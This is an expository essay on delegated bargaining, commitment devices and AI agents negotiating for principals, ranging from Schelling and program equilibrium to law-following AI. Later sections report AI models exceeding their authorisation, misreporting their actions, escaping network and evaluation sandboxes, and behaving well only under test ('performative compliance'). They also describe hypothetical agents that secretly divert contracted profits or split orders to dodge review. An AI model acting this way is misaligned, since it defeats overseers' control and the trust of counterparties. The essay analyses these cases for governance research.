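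Leaders can also loosen their domestic constraints, which weakens the excuse that a deal would never pass at home. *The Ratification Premium* is part of the research on how even democratic leaders overcome these constraints, such as by bargaining with other elites. President Carter's staff offered public works projects and other inducements to help win over wavering senators on the Panama treaty. A foreign government that knows leaders can do this can respond to a warning that the Senate will refuse by asking the president to try harder to win its support.

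The conjecture is fairly reliable when the constraint is real and visible and there is still a deal both sides would accept, but it is a poor guide when each side has to guess at the other's limits.

### Limits that the other side cannot check

A buyer's agent can claim a ceiling of 55 whether or not it has one, just as an unreliable seller can claim to be reliable.

Suppose a seller who hears this claim must either hold out for 60 or accept 47.5. Accepting earns 7.5 for certain. Holding out earns 20 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true, so the seller should hold out unless at least 62.5 percent of such claims are true. If all buyers claim to have the ceiling but only half do, the seller holds out. The buyers with a real ceiling then get no deal, although any price between 40 and 55 would have benefited both sides. A genuine limit hurts the buyer in this market, the kind of reversal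 Tarar found possible.

The other party can bluff too. A party that doubts ratification will demand better terms, so, as Putnam notes, it has a reason to exaggerate its doubts. The supplier can say "I'm not sure your owner will approve this" just to get a higher price.

Negotiators would like to convince the other side that their principal will certainly approve this deal but would probably refuse one that was slightly worse for it. Putnam calls the win-set, the range of deals the principal would approve, "kinky" in this case. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Byrd to Germany and discussed his own political problems at length with Schmidt. He persuaded Schmidt that immediate decontrol of oil prices was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was feasible. A negotiator can also submit a trial agreement to the principal and let it fail, which proves that it was outside the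 win-set.

This persuasion depends on knowledge that negotiators often lack. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries. Ratification can fail only when negotiators lack some of this knowledge, because negotiators who knew both win-sets exactly would never submit a deal that one side would reject.

Software could make an agent's limits easier to check. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes how the European Union's planned digital identity wallet could hold a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. A merchant could verify the agent's authority before selling, but would also learn how much to ask for. The buyer would do better with a certificate that the principal approves this particular price, without revealing the ceiling.

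A verified ceiling of €100 would not prove that the user would refuse to pay €110, because the user could issue a new mandate. Schelling's effect depends on the limit being hard to change, as when a legislature will not meet again in time or an agent has irrevocable instructions.

### What approval leaves uncertain

In February 2003 the Turkish parliament allowed American advance teams to modernise airports and seaports for a planned military deployment. That vote led negotiators on both sides to expect parliament to approve the deployment itself, but on 1 March it failed to do so.

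Even approval of the whole deal settles only whether the signer had authority. Suppose a seller's principal approves nine out of ten deals that its agent provisionally accepts, and then delivers on nine out of ten of those. If the buyer pays before approval, with no refund, the probability p of performance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the buyer waits for approval before paying, p rises to 0.9, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that the principal won't deliver. With the costs from the earlier example about parts, waiting raises the Nash price from 46.7 to 53 and makes each side better off by 2.7.

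A workshop owner who has personally confirmed an order cannot later claim that his agent exceeded its limit. But his approval does not stop him from switching to a cheaper supplier, and an AI company's approval does not stop its agents from launching a forbidden training run.

### When a human should approve an AI agent's deal

With a *pre-approved mandate*, the agent can close a deal in seconds. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) recommends giving AI agents clearly defined authority from the outset, and compares this to banks requiring explicit authorisation for specific transactions. But as in the courier example, the limits rarely cover everything the principal cares about. PYMNTS, a payments news site, describes a user who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent could choose a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the cost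 into several charges without asking again or exceeding the budget.

The cautious alternative is for a person to approve every deal. In the simplest of Rida's four degrees of delegation, the agent may fill a shopping cart but needs an explicit "yes" before it buys. This protects the user's choice but becomes impractical when there are many deals. If an agent negotiates 200 purchases a day and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take almost 17 hours. A tired reviewer would probably start approving deals without reading them.

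Waiting for approval also creates a risk for the other side. If the supplier has to hold a price of €9,000 for a week, the owner can confirm the order if steel prices rise and refuse it if they fall, without paying for that choice. The supplier can respond by charging more or by letting the offer expire after an hour, but a short deadline puts more pressure on the reviewer to approve without checking.

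Many firms will probably prefer a *threshold*, with the agent closing smaller deals and a person reviewing larger ones. If ten of the 200 purchases exceed the threshold, the reviews take 50 minutes. But an agent with a $10,000 threshold could avoid review by splitting a $25,000 order into three. A limit on total spending per supplier or per month would catch this. The threshold can also affect the price. A seller who would hold out for $10,400 might accept $9,900 to avoid a week's delay, which gives the buyer a small version of Schelling's advantage. The same seller could instead offer the agent a deal just under the threshold because nobody will review it.

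Spending thresholds and budgets don't measure risk very well, because a cheap contract can renew automatically for years or expose the principal to unlimited liability. So approval rules need to cover the terms of the deal as well as its price.

### The Legal Context Protocol

The Legal Context Protocol is a draft open standard for recording the terms that an AI agent accepts. The American Arbitration Association, which handles disputes outside the courts, and Integra Ledger oversee it. The seller publishes its terms at a predictable web address, and the buyer's agent reads them before it pays. The parties keep their own copies of the terms and record a *hash* with the payment. The hash is a short fingerprint of the document, and altering the text changes it. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the hash from its copy to show which version applied.

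The protocol has four levels. At the lowest, going ahead with a purchase counts as consent. The second adds the fingerprint, and the third adds a signed acceptance. The fourth adds details such as how to resolve a dispute or return a purchase.

Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* gives an example of approval above a threshold. A company's purchasing agent may sign commitments below $10,000 on its own. The agent negotiates an annual minimum spend of $25,000, so the company's software sends the deal to a person. The agent signs only after that person has read the terms, the proposed commitment and the dispute clauses, and approved the deal.

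In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* described the protocol as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal and does not make an agreement enforceable. Any pause comes from the buyer's own rules. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* recommends human review above a threshold the buyer chooses. PYMNTS overstated the protocol's role when it reported that the protocol itself halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off.

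This arrangement helps the buyer control its agent more than it helps the seller judge the agent's promise. In the worked example, the buyer's approval rules stay in the buyer's records. The signed acceptance covers the terms, the details of the agreement and the time. The agent produces it even when a person has approved the deal. A seller who wanted to know whether anyone had reviewed the $25,000 commitment would probably have to ask.

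### Anthropic's reported negotiating norms

On 18 October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the report, the company wants to understand how lawyers serve their clients while respecting a fair outcome. It is considering "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The norms would cover how often an agent should ask its user for guidance and how it should judge whether another AI system is reliable without becoming ever more suspicious.

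Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's mission and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares this document to a power of attorney. Clubic compares it to the mandate in French civil law, under which a representative cannot act beyond the powers granted. The information comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, so these are ideas under discussion and may never become product rules. In April, after its Project Deal trading experiment, the company said publicly that the policy and legal frameworks for such agents did not yet exist.

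News outlets disagree about who would use the signed document. IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则* describes it as a way for users to confirm the task and the rules to their own agent. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic studia le regole per gli agenti AI che negoziano per te* suggests that agents could use such documents to check one another's mandates. If only the owner's agent could read it, the tubing supplier would still have to trust the agent's claim that €9,000 was within its limit.

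## Fixed instructions as a way to commit

A mandate protects a principal from its own agent, but a principal can also use one against the other side by giving the agent a limit it cannot exceed and making sure the other side knows about it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, even when both sides know everything about each other's finances.

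### Schelling's delegate

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller knows this, and the buyer wants to pay only $16,000. Saying he won't go higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so his refusal is genuine, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

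Sending a delegate with fixed instructions can serve the same purpose as the bet. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay no more than $16,000, and the board's constitution prevents it from meeting again for several months. Directors bargaining in person could agree to pay more, but their agent cannot, so the agent gets the lower price.

This works only if the seller can see the limit and understands that the agent cannot exceed it. A limit the seller doesn't know about just takes away the buyer's flexibility. The limit must also be hard to change before the talks end. The seller must learn of it before making his own commitment, because there is no sale if he has already bound himself to $19,000.

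Schelling also noticed that the seller can try to undo the arrangement by going around the person he is bargaining with. He can offer the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave that person with nothing from the bet. Similarly, he can bypass an agent and go directly to the board. Delegation therefore works best when the principal cannot be reached, as when a messenger is too far away to get new orders before the deadline.

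An agent with its own interests can also be useful. When settling a claim out of court, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

### Instructions that everyone can see

The part from the earlier example costs the seller 40 to make and is worth 80 to the buyer after preparation. Suppose for now that delivery is certain and that the seller can quote only 50 or 60, which the buyer's agent then accepts or refuses. Without instructions, the agent accepts 60, so the seller quotes 60 and each side gains 20. If the seller can see that the agent has a fixed instruction to refuse any price above 50, quoting 60 earns the seller nothing and quoting 50 earns 10, so the seller quotes 50 and the buyer gains 30.

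Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied a less direct kind of instruction, which is the way owners pay their managers. Two firms each have an owner who cares only about profit. Each owner first chooses a pay rule that rewards the manager for

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

The managers, who know both pay rules, then decide how much to produce. A manager rewarded for sales produces more than the profit-maximising amount. The rival manager foresees this and does best by producing less.

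As an invented example of the effect in their model, suppose the market price is 100 minus the two firms' total output and each unit costs 40 to make.

| Pay rules | Output of A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reward profit only | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| A's also rewards sales (α = 0.625) | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both also reward sales (α = 0.7) | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

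Either owner gains by distorting their own manager's incentives if the other owner does not do the same. If both do it, both end up worse off than if they had told their managers to maximise profit.

The direction of the distortion depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, owners pay their managers to keep sales low. A manager who charges more encourages the rival to charge more as well.

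These results assume that managers are risk-neutral, that pay depends only on the firm's own profit and sales, and that each manager knows the other's contract. Fershtman and Judd defend the last assumption by pointing out that firms rarely change such contracts, so managers who compete repeatedly would eventually learn each other's incentives.

Visible contracts can also produce cooperation. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show that when everyone knows the contracts, the principals can make any *Pareto optimal* outcome of the original game the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. The equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, meaning it doesn't rely on threats that a player would not carry out when the time came. In the example, the firms could each produce 15 units, sell them at 70 and earn 450.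 They would need a different kind of contract from the one in the table, and their customers would pay a higher price.

### Secret instructions

According to *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), critics harshly attacked the assumption that outsiders can see the contracts between principals and their agents. A seller who can't see the buyer's instruction to the agent can't respond to it, so a tougher instruction does not lower the quote. Suppose the good is worth 80 to the buyer and the seller is going to quote 60. An order to refuse anything above 50 would cost the buyer a gain of 20, so a buyer who expects that quote will tell the agent to accept it.

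*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) states the general result in terms of Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Unobservable contracts do not work as commitments if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. A contract term meant only to motivate the agent or to share risk can then also commit the agent. For example, a rival who knows that firms in a trade must pay commission can partly predict how their salespeople will bargain. An AI agent needs no commission, so an outsider may be able to infer less about its secret instructions.

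Katz's result does not rule out that the seller quotes 50 because it expects the agent to refuse 60. The buyer then loses nothing by ordering the agent to refuse, because the seller never quotes 60. This is also a Nash equilibrium, but a buyer who bargained in person could not sustain it, because everyone would know that he would accept 60 if he had to.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that hiring a delegate can make this outcome likely. In their example, the first player offers the second either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the offer is refused. The second player can hire a tough delegate, who earns a fee only by refusing $1 or accepting $5, or a weak one, who earns it by accepting either. The first player sees the delegate but not the contract, and should offer $5 if the delegate is more than 80% likely to be tough.

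In one equilibrium, nobody hires a delegate, because the first player would assume that any delegate was weak and offer $1. Koçkesen and Ok find this belief unreasonable. Somebody who hired a weak delegate would pay the fee and still receive only $1, so the presence of a delegate suggests a tough contract. The argument requires that hiring a delegate costs something, but less than the gain, and that nobody changes the contract once play has begun. It probably applies poorly to AI agents, because a firm that already uses one for all its purchases pays almost nothing extra to send it to another negotiation.

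Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also find that delegation can help when nobody observes it. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent instructions or incentives, whether the interaction can repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. The part example shows why the likelihood of observation matters. Suppose the seller inspects the instruction with probability v before quoting. An order to refuse above 50 gives the buyer at least 30v, since an informed seller will quote 50. If uninformed sellers quote 60, always accepting that price gives the buyer 20. The buyer therefore does better to give the order when v is above two thirds. An uninformed seller can work this out and will also quote 50, so the buyer gets the full benefit even from sellers who never see the instruction.

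People are tempted to lie when nobody can check their claims. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which one player divided money and another could veto the division. The first player could hand the decision to a third person, but the player with the veto could not verify whether this had happened. A significant number of players made the decision themselves and said that they had delegated it. Similarly, a buyer's agent that says a secret ceiling prevents it from offering more could be lying.

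### Instructions that the principal can change

Visibility does not help much if the principal can easily change the instruction. A seller who sees the order to refuse prices above 50 can still quote 60 and wait, because the buyer would rather raise the ceiling and gain 20 than lose the deal. A seller who foresees this has no reason to quote 50. The buyer could also change the order secretly, displaying the order to refuse above 50 while privately telling the agent to accept 60 just before the deadline. That would protect the buyer from losing the deal, but a seller who suspects a private order will hold out for 60.

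Delay can preserve part of the advantage. Suppose changing the ceiling takes a week, the delay costs each side 3, and the parties then trade at 60. A ceiling of 50 still fails, because the seller gains 10 by accepting it and 17 by waiting. But a ceiling of 58 works, because the seller gains 18 by accepting it and only 17 by waiting. The buyer then pays 2 less than it would have without the ceiling.

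In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics (2000) prove a result of this kind for a seller who bargains through an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its own contract, but the time this takes preserves some of the commitment effect. Delegation always brings a gain if the players are patient enough, though the gain is smaller in markets where traders can search efficiently for other partners.

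### When two rigid delegates meet

The seller can use the same tactic as the buyer. If both principals set strict limits, such as a buyer's ceiling of 50 and a seller's floor of 70, their agents cannot reach a deal.

Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make a firm offer wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's letter arrives. Two AI agents that send final offers in the same second could have the same problem.

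Each side might avoid this by committing only when the other has not. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) explains why both may still commit. In his model, the bargainers decide at the same time whether to try to commit themselves to a demand. Each then learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. If their demands are incompatible and neither backs down, they reach no agreement, even though each knew at the outset what a deal was worth to the other.

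A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a principal might be tempted to fix its instruction. Suppose each principal can try to do so, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. Both sides can then see which instructions are fixed, and a principal that can still change its instruction does so. The price is 50 if only the buyer's instruction is fixed, 70 if only the seller's is, and 60 if neither is.

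If neither side tries to commit, each gains 20. A buyer who tries alone expects 24 and leaves the seller with 16. If both try, each expects 16.8, and 16 percent of their negotiations end without a deal. Trying is the better choice whatever the other side does, since 24 beats 20 and 16.8 beats 16. Both sides therefore try, and each expects 16.8 instead of the 20 it would gain if neither could commit.

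If an attempt to commit is more likely than not to succeed, a side that is sure the other will try does better to stay flexible. More reliable commitment devices can therefore discourage people from using them against each other, but they also make committing first more valuable.

Bargainers who take rigid positions can still reach agreement. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models commitments that come from a penalty for conceding, whose size depends on the players' demands. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. As the penalty becomes very large, the model predicts a single division, the Kalai solution, in which the players' gains are in a fixed proportion. Two newly deployed agents with no shared history may not be familiar with each other in this sense.

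### Showing a system prompt

An operator usually instructs a language-model agent through a *system prompt*, a text that the model receives before the conversation begins. The prompt might include the sentence "Refuse any price above 50." The operator can show the prompt to the seller, but can still replace it unnoticed or run a second agent with a higher price limit.

Unlike Schelling's messenger, an AI agent is normally within reach during bargaining. If two agents finish bargaining in two seconds, no person can intervene in time, which might have a similar effect to putting the agent out of reach. But the buyer could write software in advance that raises the ceiling whenever a seller refuses 50.

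An outside host could make the prompt more credible by publishing it, running the agent and blocking changes until the negotiation ends. Schelling imagined specialised institutions whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, and the host would need the same reputation. The host would also have to be the only way to reach a deal with the buyer, because otherwise the seller could phone the owner instead.

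Even a prompt that nobody can change may not hold the agent to its limit. Schelling describes how a negotiator can undo an opponent's commitment by arguing that it does not cover the case at hand. A seller might offer the part at 50 plus a compulsory handling fee of 10 and persuade the agent that a fee is not a price. The seller would find it harder to get past a payment account that rejects any charge above 50, but that account would also reject a useful order for two parts at 45 each.

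### Programs that read each other's code

A program can make its choice depend on the other side's program. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, explains that each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action, possibly at random. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

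Suppose two AI companies must each choose between limiting their training runs and racing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both prefer a world where both hold back to one where both race. If they choose separately, they race. Now let each submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

Both companies hold back. If one of them submits a program that always races, the texts no longer match and the other program races too, so the company gains nothing by switching. This works even if the companies have no reputations and play only once. But the test is fragile, because one extra space in either file would make both companies race.

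Looser conditions can produce no answer at all. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each *commitment device*, such as a program or a lawyer, respond to the other player's chosen device instead of that player's final action.

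In the divorce example, a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. Both spouses do best to hire flexible lawyers, because a spouse who switches to a tough one only makes the other spouse's lawyer aggressive too.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, in two-player games where both players know all the payoffs, a suitable set of devices can make any feasible average result an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. Some of these results need a lottery. Suppose each of two firms earns 10 if it enters a market alone, 1 if both enter and nothing if it stays out. The devices can choose one firm to enter through a lottery that neither firm can rig, so that each earns 5 on average. Both firms remain free to play without a device.

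This result allows many outcomes, which is also a weakness for bargaining. If programs can support a price of 50, 60 or 70, the buyer and seller still have to agree on which programs to submit.

### Leskelä's doubts about transparency

Reading another program is useful only if the reader can work out what it will do. In a survey of ways advanced AI systems might make credible commitments, Leskelä doubts that current methods will produce systems simple enough to read. Systems trained at large scale may be as hard to interpret as brains. Researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still cannot explain most of how they work together. Advanced systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to read, because others would then be more willing to trade with them. Even so, such a system could have secretly changed something in its surroundings before letting anyone inspect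 it.

Leskelä also considers a much more capable arbitrator, which several AI systems would build together to check one another's intentions. It might cost more than the extra trade is worth. A cheaper alternative is a chain of trust, in which two agents that cannot read each other both trust a third. Simple automatic devices are easier to understand than whole agents, but they cannot express most complicated contracts and may respond badly to events their makers did not foresee. Leskelä mentions nuclear systems that nearly launched by mistake because of unusual weather.

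Leskelä thinks cooperative commitments may be easier to make than threats, because the other side has a reason to help verify them. A seller might be willing to inspect evidence that the buyer will pay, but refuse to inspect evidence that the buyer's agent must reject a price of 60. A visible ceiling is a threat to walk away, so Schelling's tactic may be harder to use against a seller who knows how it works.

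Strategic delegation has the same transparency problem, since a delegate as complex as its principal may be no easier to understand. Leskelä suggests training an agent for a single negotiation and letting the other side watch the training. But Leskelä doubts that bargaining can be separated neatly from enforcement, because carrying out the deal would presumably still require a more generally capable agent.

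### The performer remains free

The models of delegation mostly end once the delegates have chosen. In program equilibrium, the program's output is the player's action, so if the program outputs "hold back", the player holds back. An agent negotiating a trade usually outputs a promise, which somebody else has to carry out later.

A seller who sees that the buyer's agent has a fixed order to refuse any price above 50 knows what the agent will sign, but not whether the owner will pay 50 when the invoice arrives. The order can also make the seller less likely to deliver. Suppose the buyer pays on delivery and the seller's cost rises from 40 to 52 after they sign. At a price of 60, the seller would still gain 8 by delivering, but at 50 it would lose 2 and prefer to break the deal, unless a penalty or the risk to its reputation deterred it.

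The two AI companies have a different problem. Their negotiating programs might match exactly and agree to hold back for six months. But the research agents that launch training runs are separate programs with their own instructions and targets, and the agreement doesn't change what they do. To rely on the promise, each company would need evidence about the other's research agents, or a means of enforcement that still works after the negotiating programs have stopped running.

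## Subordinates who break the agreement, and what the other side infers

In 2022 Cullen O'Keefe, now research director at the Institute for Law & AI, asked in a series of forum posts whether two AI companies could make a deal that their AI systems would have to honour years later. He thought this unlikely unless each company could show the other that its systems would obey the law.

### Firms X and Y

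In O'Keefe's example, firms X and Y lead the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Each is tempted to neglect safety to build it first. They could instead agree to share the profits from AGI and adopt the same minimum safety measures. O'Keefe ignores competition law, which might forbid such a deal.

He starts from the fact that a company acts only through its agents. Today these are mostly employees, but after AGI, AI systems would do much of the work, including earning the profits that X and Y agreed to share. X therefore has to rely on Y's AI agent as well as on Y's managers.

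Developers want their agents to be *intent-aligned*, meaning that an agent reliably acts as its principal intends. O'Keefe argues that, by default, such an agent has an incentive to break the law when doing so helps its principal. If Y's agent aims to maximise the value of Y's shares, handing part of the profits to X works against that goal.

A capable agent could also avoid the payment in ways that are hard for X to undo. It might create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends cheques straight to Y's shareholders. The money might never pass through Y's accounts, so X would struggle to reach it even after finding out. Or Y's agent might corrupt the legal process so that X could not enforce a good claim at a reasonable cost.

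X can foresee all this before it signs. Suppose X expects to earn 40 by racing, while the agreement would pay it 50, or nothing if Y's agent diverts the money. X should sign only if it thinks the probability that Y will perform is at least 0.8. If X puts that probability at 0.6, the agreement is worth only 30 to it, so it keeps racing even if Y's managers are sincere.

The example doesn't fit neatly into Putnam's distinction between a signer who won't perform and one who can't. Y's managers never ordered the diversion, but they chose the goal that led to it, and their shareholders profit. Y could in principle solve this by giving its agent a different goal. The problem would be harder to solve if the agent ignored its instructions altogether.

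### The terms O'Keefe proposed

O'Keefe's remedy is to write the agents' behaviour into the contract. Every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, deploys, uses or benefits from would have to be *law-following*. The words "benefits from" would cover the secret agent that posts the cheques. A neutral inspector would examine the agents and how the firms developed them, and would owe both firms confidentiality so that neither could use the inspection to spy on the other.

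An AI agent that obeys the law might still ignore the agreement, since contract and agency law may not bind it to its principal's promises. The firms would therefore instruct their agents to assume that the agreement binds them, and would generally have to make all their agents give it full effect. If a term is ambiguous, the reading that constrains the agents and their principals more would apply. In a dispute between the firms, neither could use AI to its advantage unless the other had free and equal access to the same technology, because the firm with better AI lawyers might otherwise win a case it deserved to lose.

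O'Keefe expected the resulting agreement to be imperfect but much better than nothing. If these terms raised the probability of performance from 0.6 to 0.9, X would value the promise at 45 and sign.

Most of that improvement has to come from the inspection, because without it, a signer's claim that its agents follow the law is just another promise about how others will act.

### Law-following and treaty-following AI

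*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a general proposal. It contrasts law-following agents with *AI henchmen*, which are loyal to their principals and break the law when doing so serves those principals and they expect to get away with it. A competent henchman would avoid offences that are easy to detect and trace, because these could cost its principal money, so its visible record might look much like a law-following agent's.

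Older proposals for law-abiding machines translated a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI systems can read and reason about laws as they are written, and they want agents with a general disposition to obey. They give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, and they don't demand perfect obedience to every law. They think the case for such agents is strongest where agents exercise government power. In some of those settings, they would require anyone deploying an agent to show first that it follows the law.

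Contract law is not among those priorities, so firm X would still need the clause requiring Y's agents to treat the agreement as binding.

*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to states. A treaty-following agent carries out its instructions unless they would violate a designated treaty. Before acting, it would look for provisions its plan might breach, compare plausible readings of them, and check the rulings of any arbitration body the treaty set up. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if that chance was too high.

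States often resist inspections that might expose their secrets, and agents that enforced the treaty on themselves would reduce the need for inspections. But each state would still have to verify that the other's agents run with the treaty text and keep running with it. A state could also send forbidden work to agents in a government department that the treaty doesn't cover.

### Objections

When O'Keefe introduced the idea in *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic objected that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The objection may be fair if the aim is to make AI behave well in general, but it is weaker in a negotiation, because Y's preferences are part of what worries X. X wants Y's agent to follow a text that X has read and agreed to.

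*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents could also cause social harm while obeying existing laws, because nobody wrote those laws for systems of superhuman speed and scale. X and Y can partly avoid this by writing their own rules, though they'd have to anticipate what future agents could do.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, asks whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. For example, if an agreement forbids training runs above a certain size, the agent could split one large run into several just below the limit. An agent that follows the spirit needs moral and social judgement, which brings back the disputes about values that law-following was supposed to avoid. O'Keefe's rule for ambiguous terms helps with vague wording, but it helps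 little when the wording clearly allows the loophole.

Strict obedience has drawbacks too. At a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, scholars discussed how people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, conclude that for many laws the right degree of obedience is probably less than perfect. A bargaining partner might want stricter obedience than that, but only up to a point, because if Y's agents refused any experiment with even a slight risk of a breach, there might be few profits to share.

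More fundamentally, developers do not know how to build such agents reliably. The workshop report accepts that intent-alignment is unsolved, and Hernandez Delgado sees no reason to think that aligning an agent with the law is any easier. Some models have detected tests and adjusted their behaviour. Hernandez Delgado therefore expects "performative compliance", in which an agent appears law-abiding under evaluation and behaves differently once oversight weakens.

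This weakens O'Keefe's inspection clause, since a neutral inspector might see only the agent's best behaviour. The agent's written reasoning may not be reliable evidence either. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments in which language models correctly explained a method of legal interpretation and then failed to apply it. An inspector might read that an agent considered the agreement and decided to comply, when something else had produced the decision.

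### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it had found in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, relied on external tools when this was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done.

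The model had also improved in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. For an agent with a research target, a limit on training runs is also an obstacle.

The press reports give no failure rates and mention no test involving an agreement with another party. OpenAI found the problem before release, so its testing worked in this case. Still, a leading developer had built a model it could not rely on to stay within its authority. A firm that signs an agreement about its agents' conduct can't assume it will do better.

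GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release, had a related weakness. Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services the target relies on. The attacks were simulated, and the comparison doesn't measure how often an agent would breach a commercial agreement.

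Monitoring may detect a breach without preventing it. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. If an agreement had forbidden any outside connection, the company would have broken it by then.

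### A hundred agents

Even a low failure rate becomes a problem when a company has many agents. If it runs 100 agents, and each independently complies with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them comply is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The company could truthfully report that its 100 agents each comply 99 percent of the time and still be more likely than not to break an agreement that allows no breaches. For a 90 percent chance that all 100 comply, each would have to comply about 99.9 percent of the time, or about 99.99 percent if there were 1,000 agents.

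The agents probably don't fail independently if they are copies of one model. They share the same training, so a situation that misleads one will probably mislead the others. In the extreme case, either all the copies comply or all of them fail. If the probability that they all fail is 0.01, the chance that all 100 comply is 0.99.

| 100 agents, each complying with probability 0.99 | Independent agents | Copies that always act alike |
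|---|---|---|
| Chance that all comply | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Average number of breaches | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all 100 breach | practically zero | 0.01 |

Copies are therefore safer when a single breach would destroy the agreement, but more dangerous when the harm comes from many breaches at once, as when 100 agents launch large training runs in the same hour. They also make poor supervisors of one another, because a copy assigned to check an agent's plan may approve it for the same reason the agent proposed it.

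The advantage of copies also shrinks over time, because the shared model may fail in each new situation. If the agents meet one unfamiliar situation a week and the shared model fails in 1 percent of them, the chance of completing a 26-week agreement without a breach is 0.77.

Digital Trends describes an incident in which more than one OpenAI agent escaped a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete an assignment. The agents eventually gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that can exchange messages may also influence one another to break their limits, so failures could cluster even among agents running on different models.

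### Kydd and Walter on extremists and moderates

When an agent breaches the agreement, the other side has to decide whether anyone intended the breach. Political scientists have studied this question in peace talks, where armed groups outside the leaders' control can attack while the leaders negotiate. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter modelled the problem in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002).

In their account, moderates on two sides want to make peace but are unsure whether they can trust each other. Extremists on one side attack to make the talks fail. The side they attack then wonders whether the other side's moderates were unable to prevent the violence or unwilling to.

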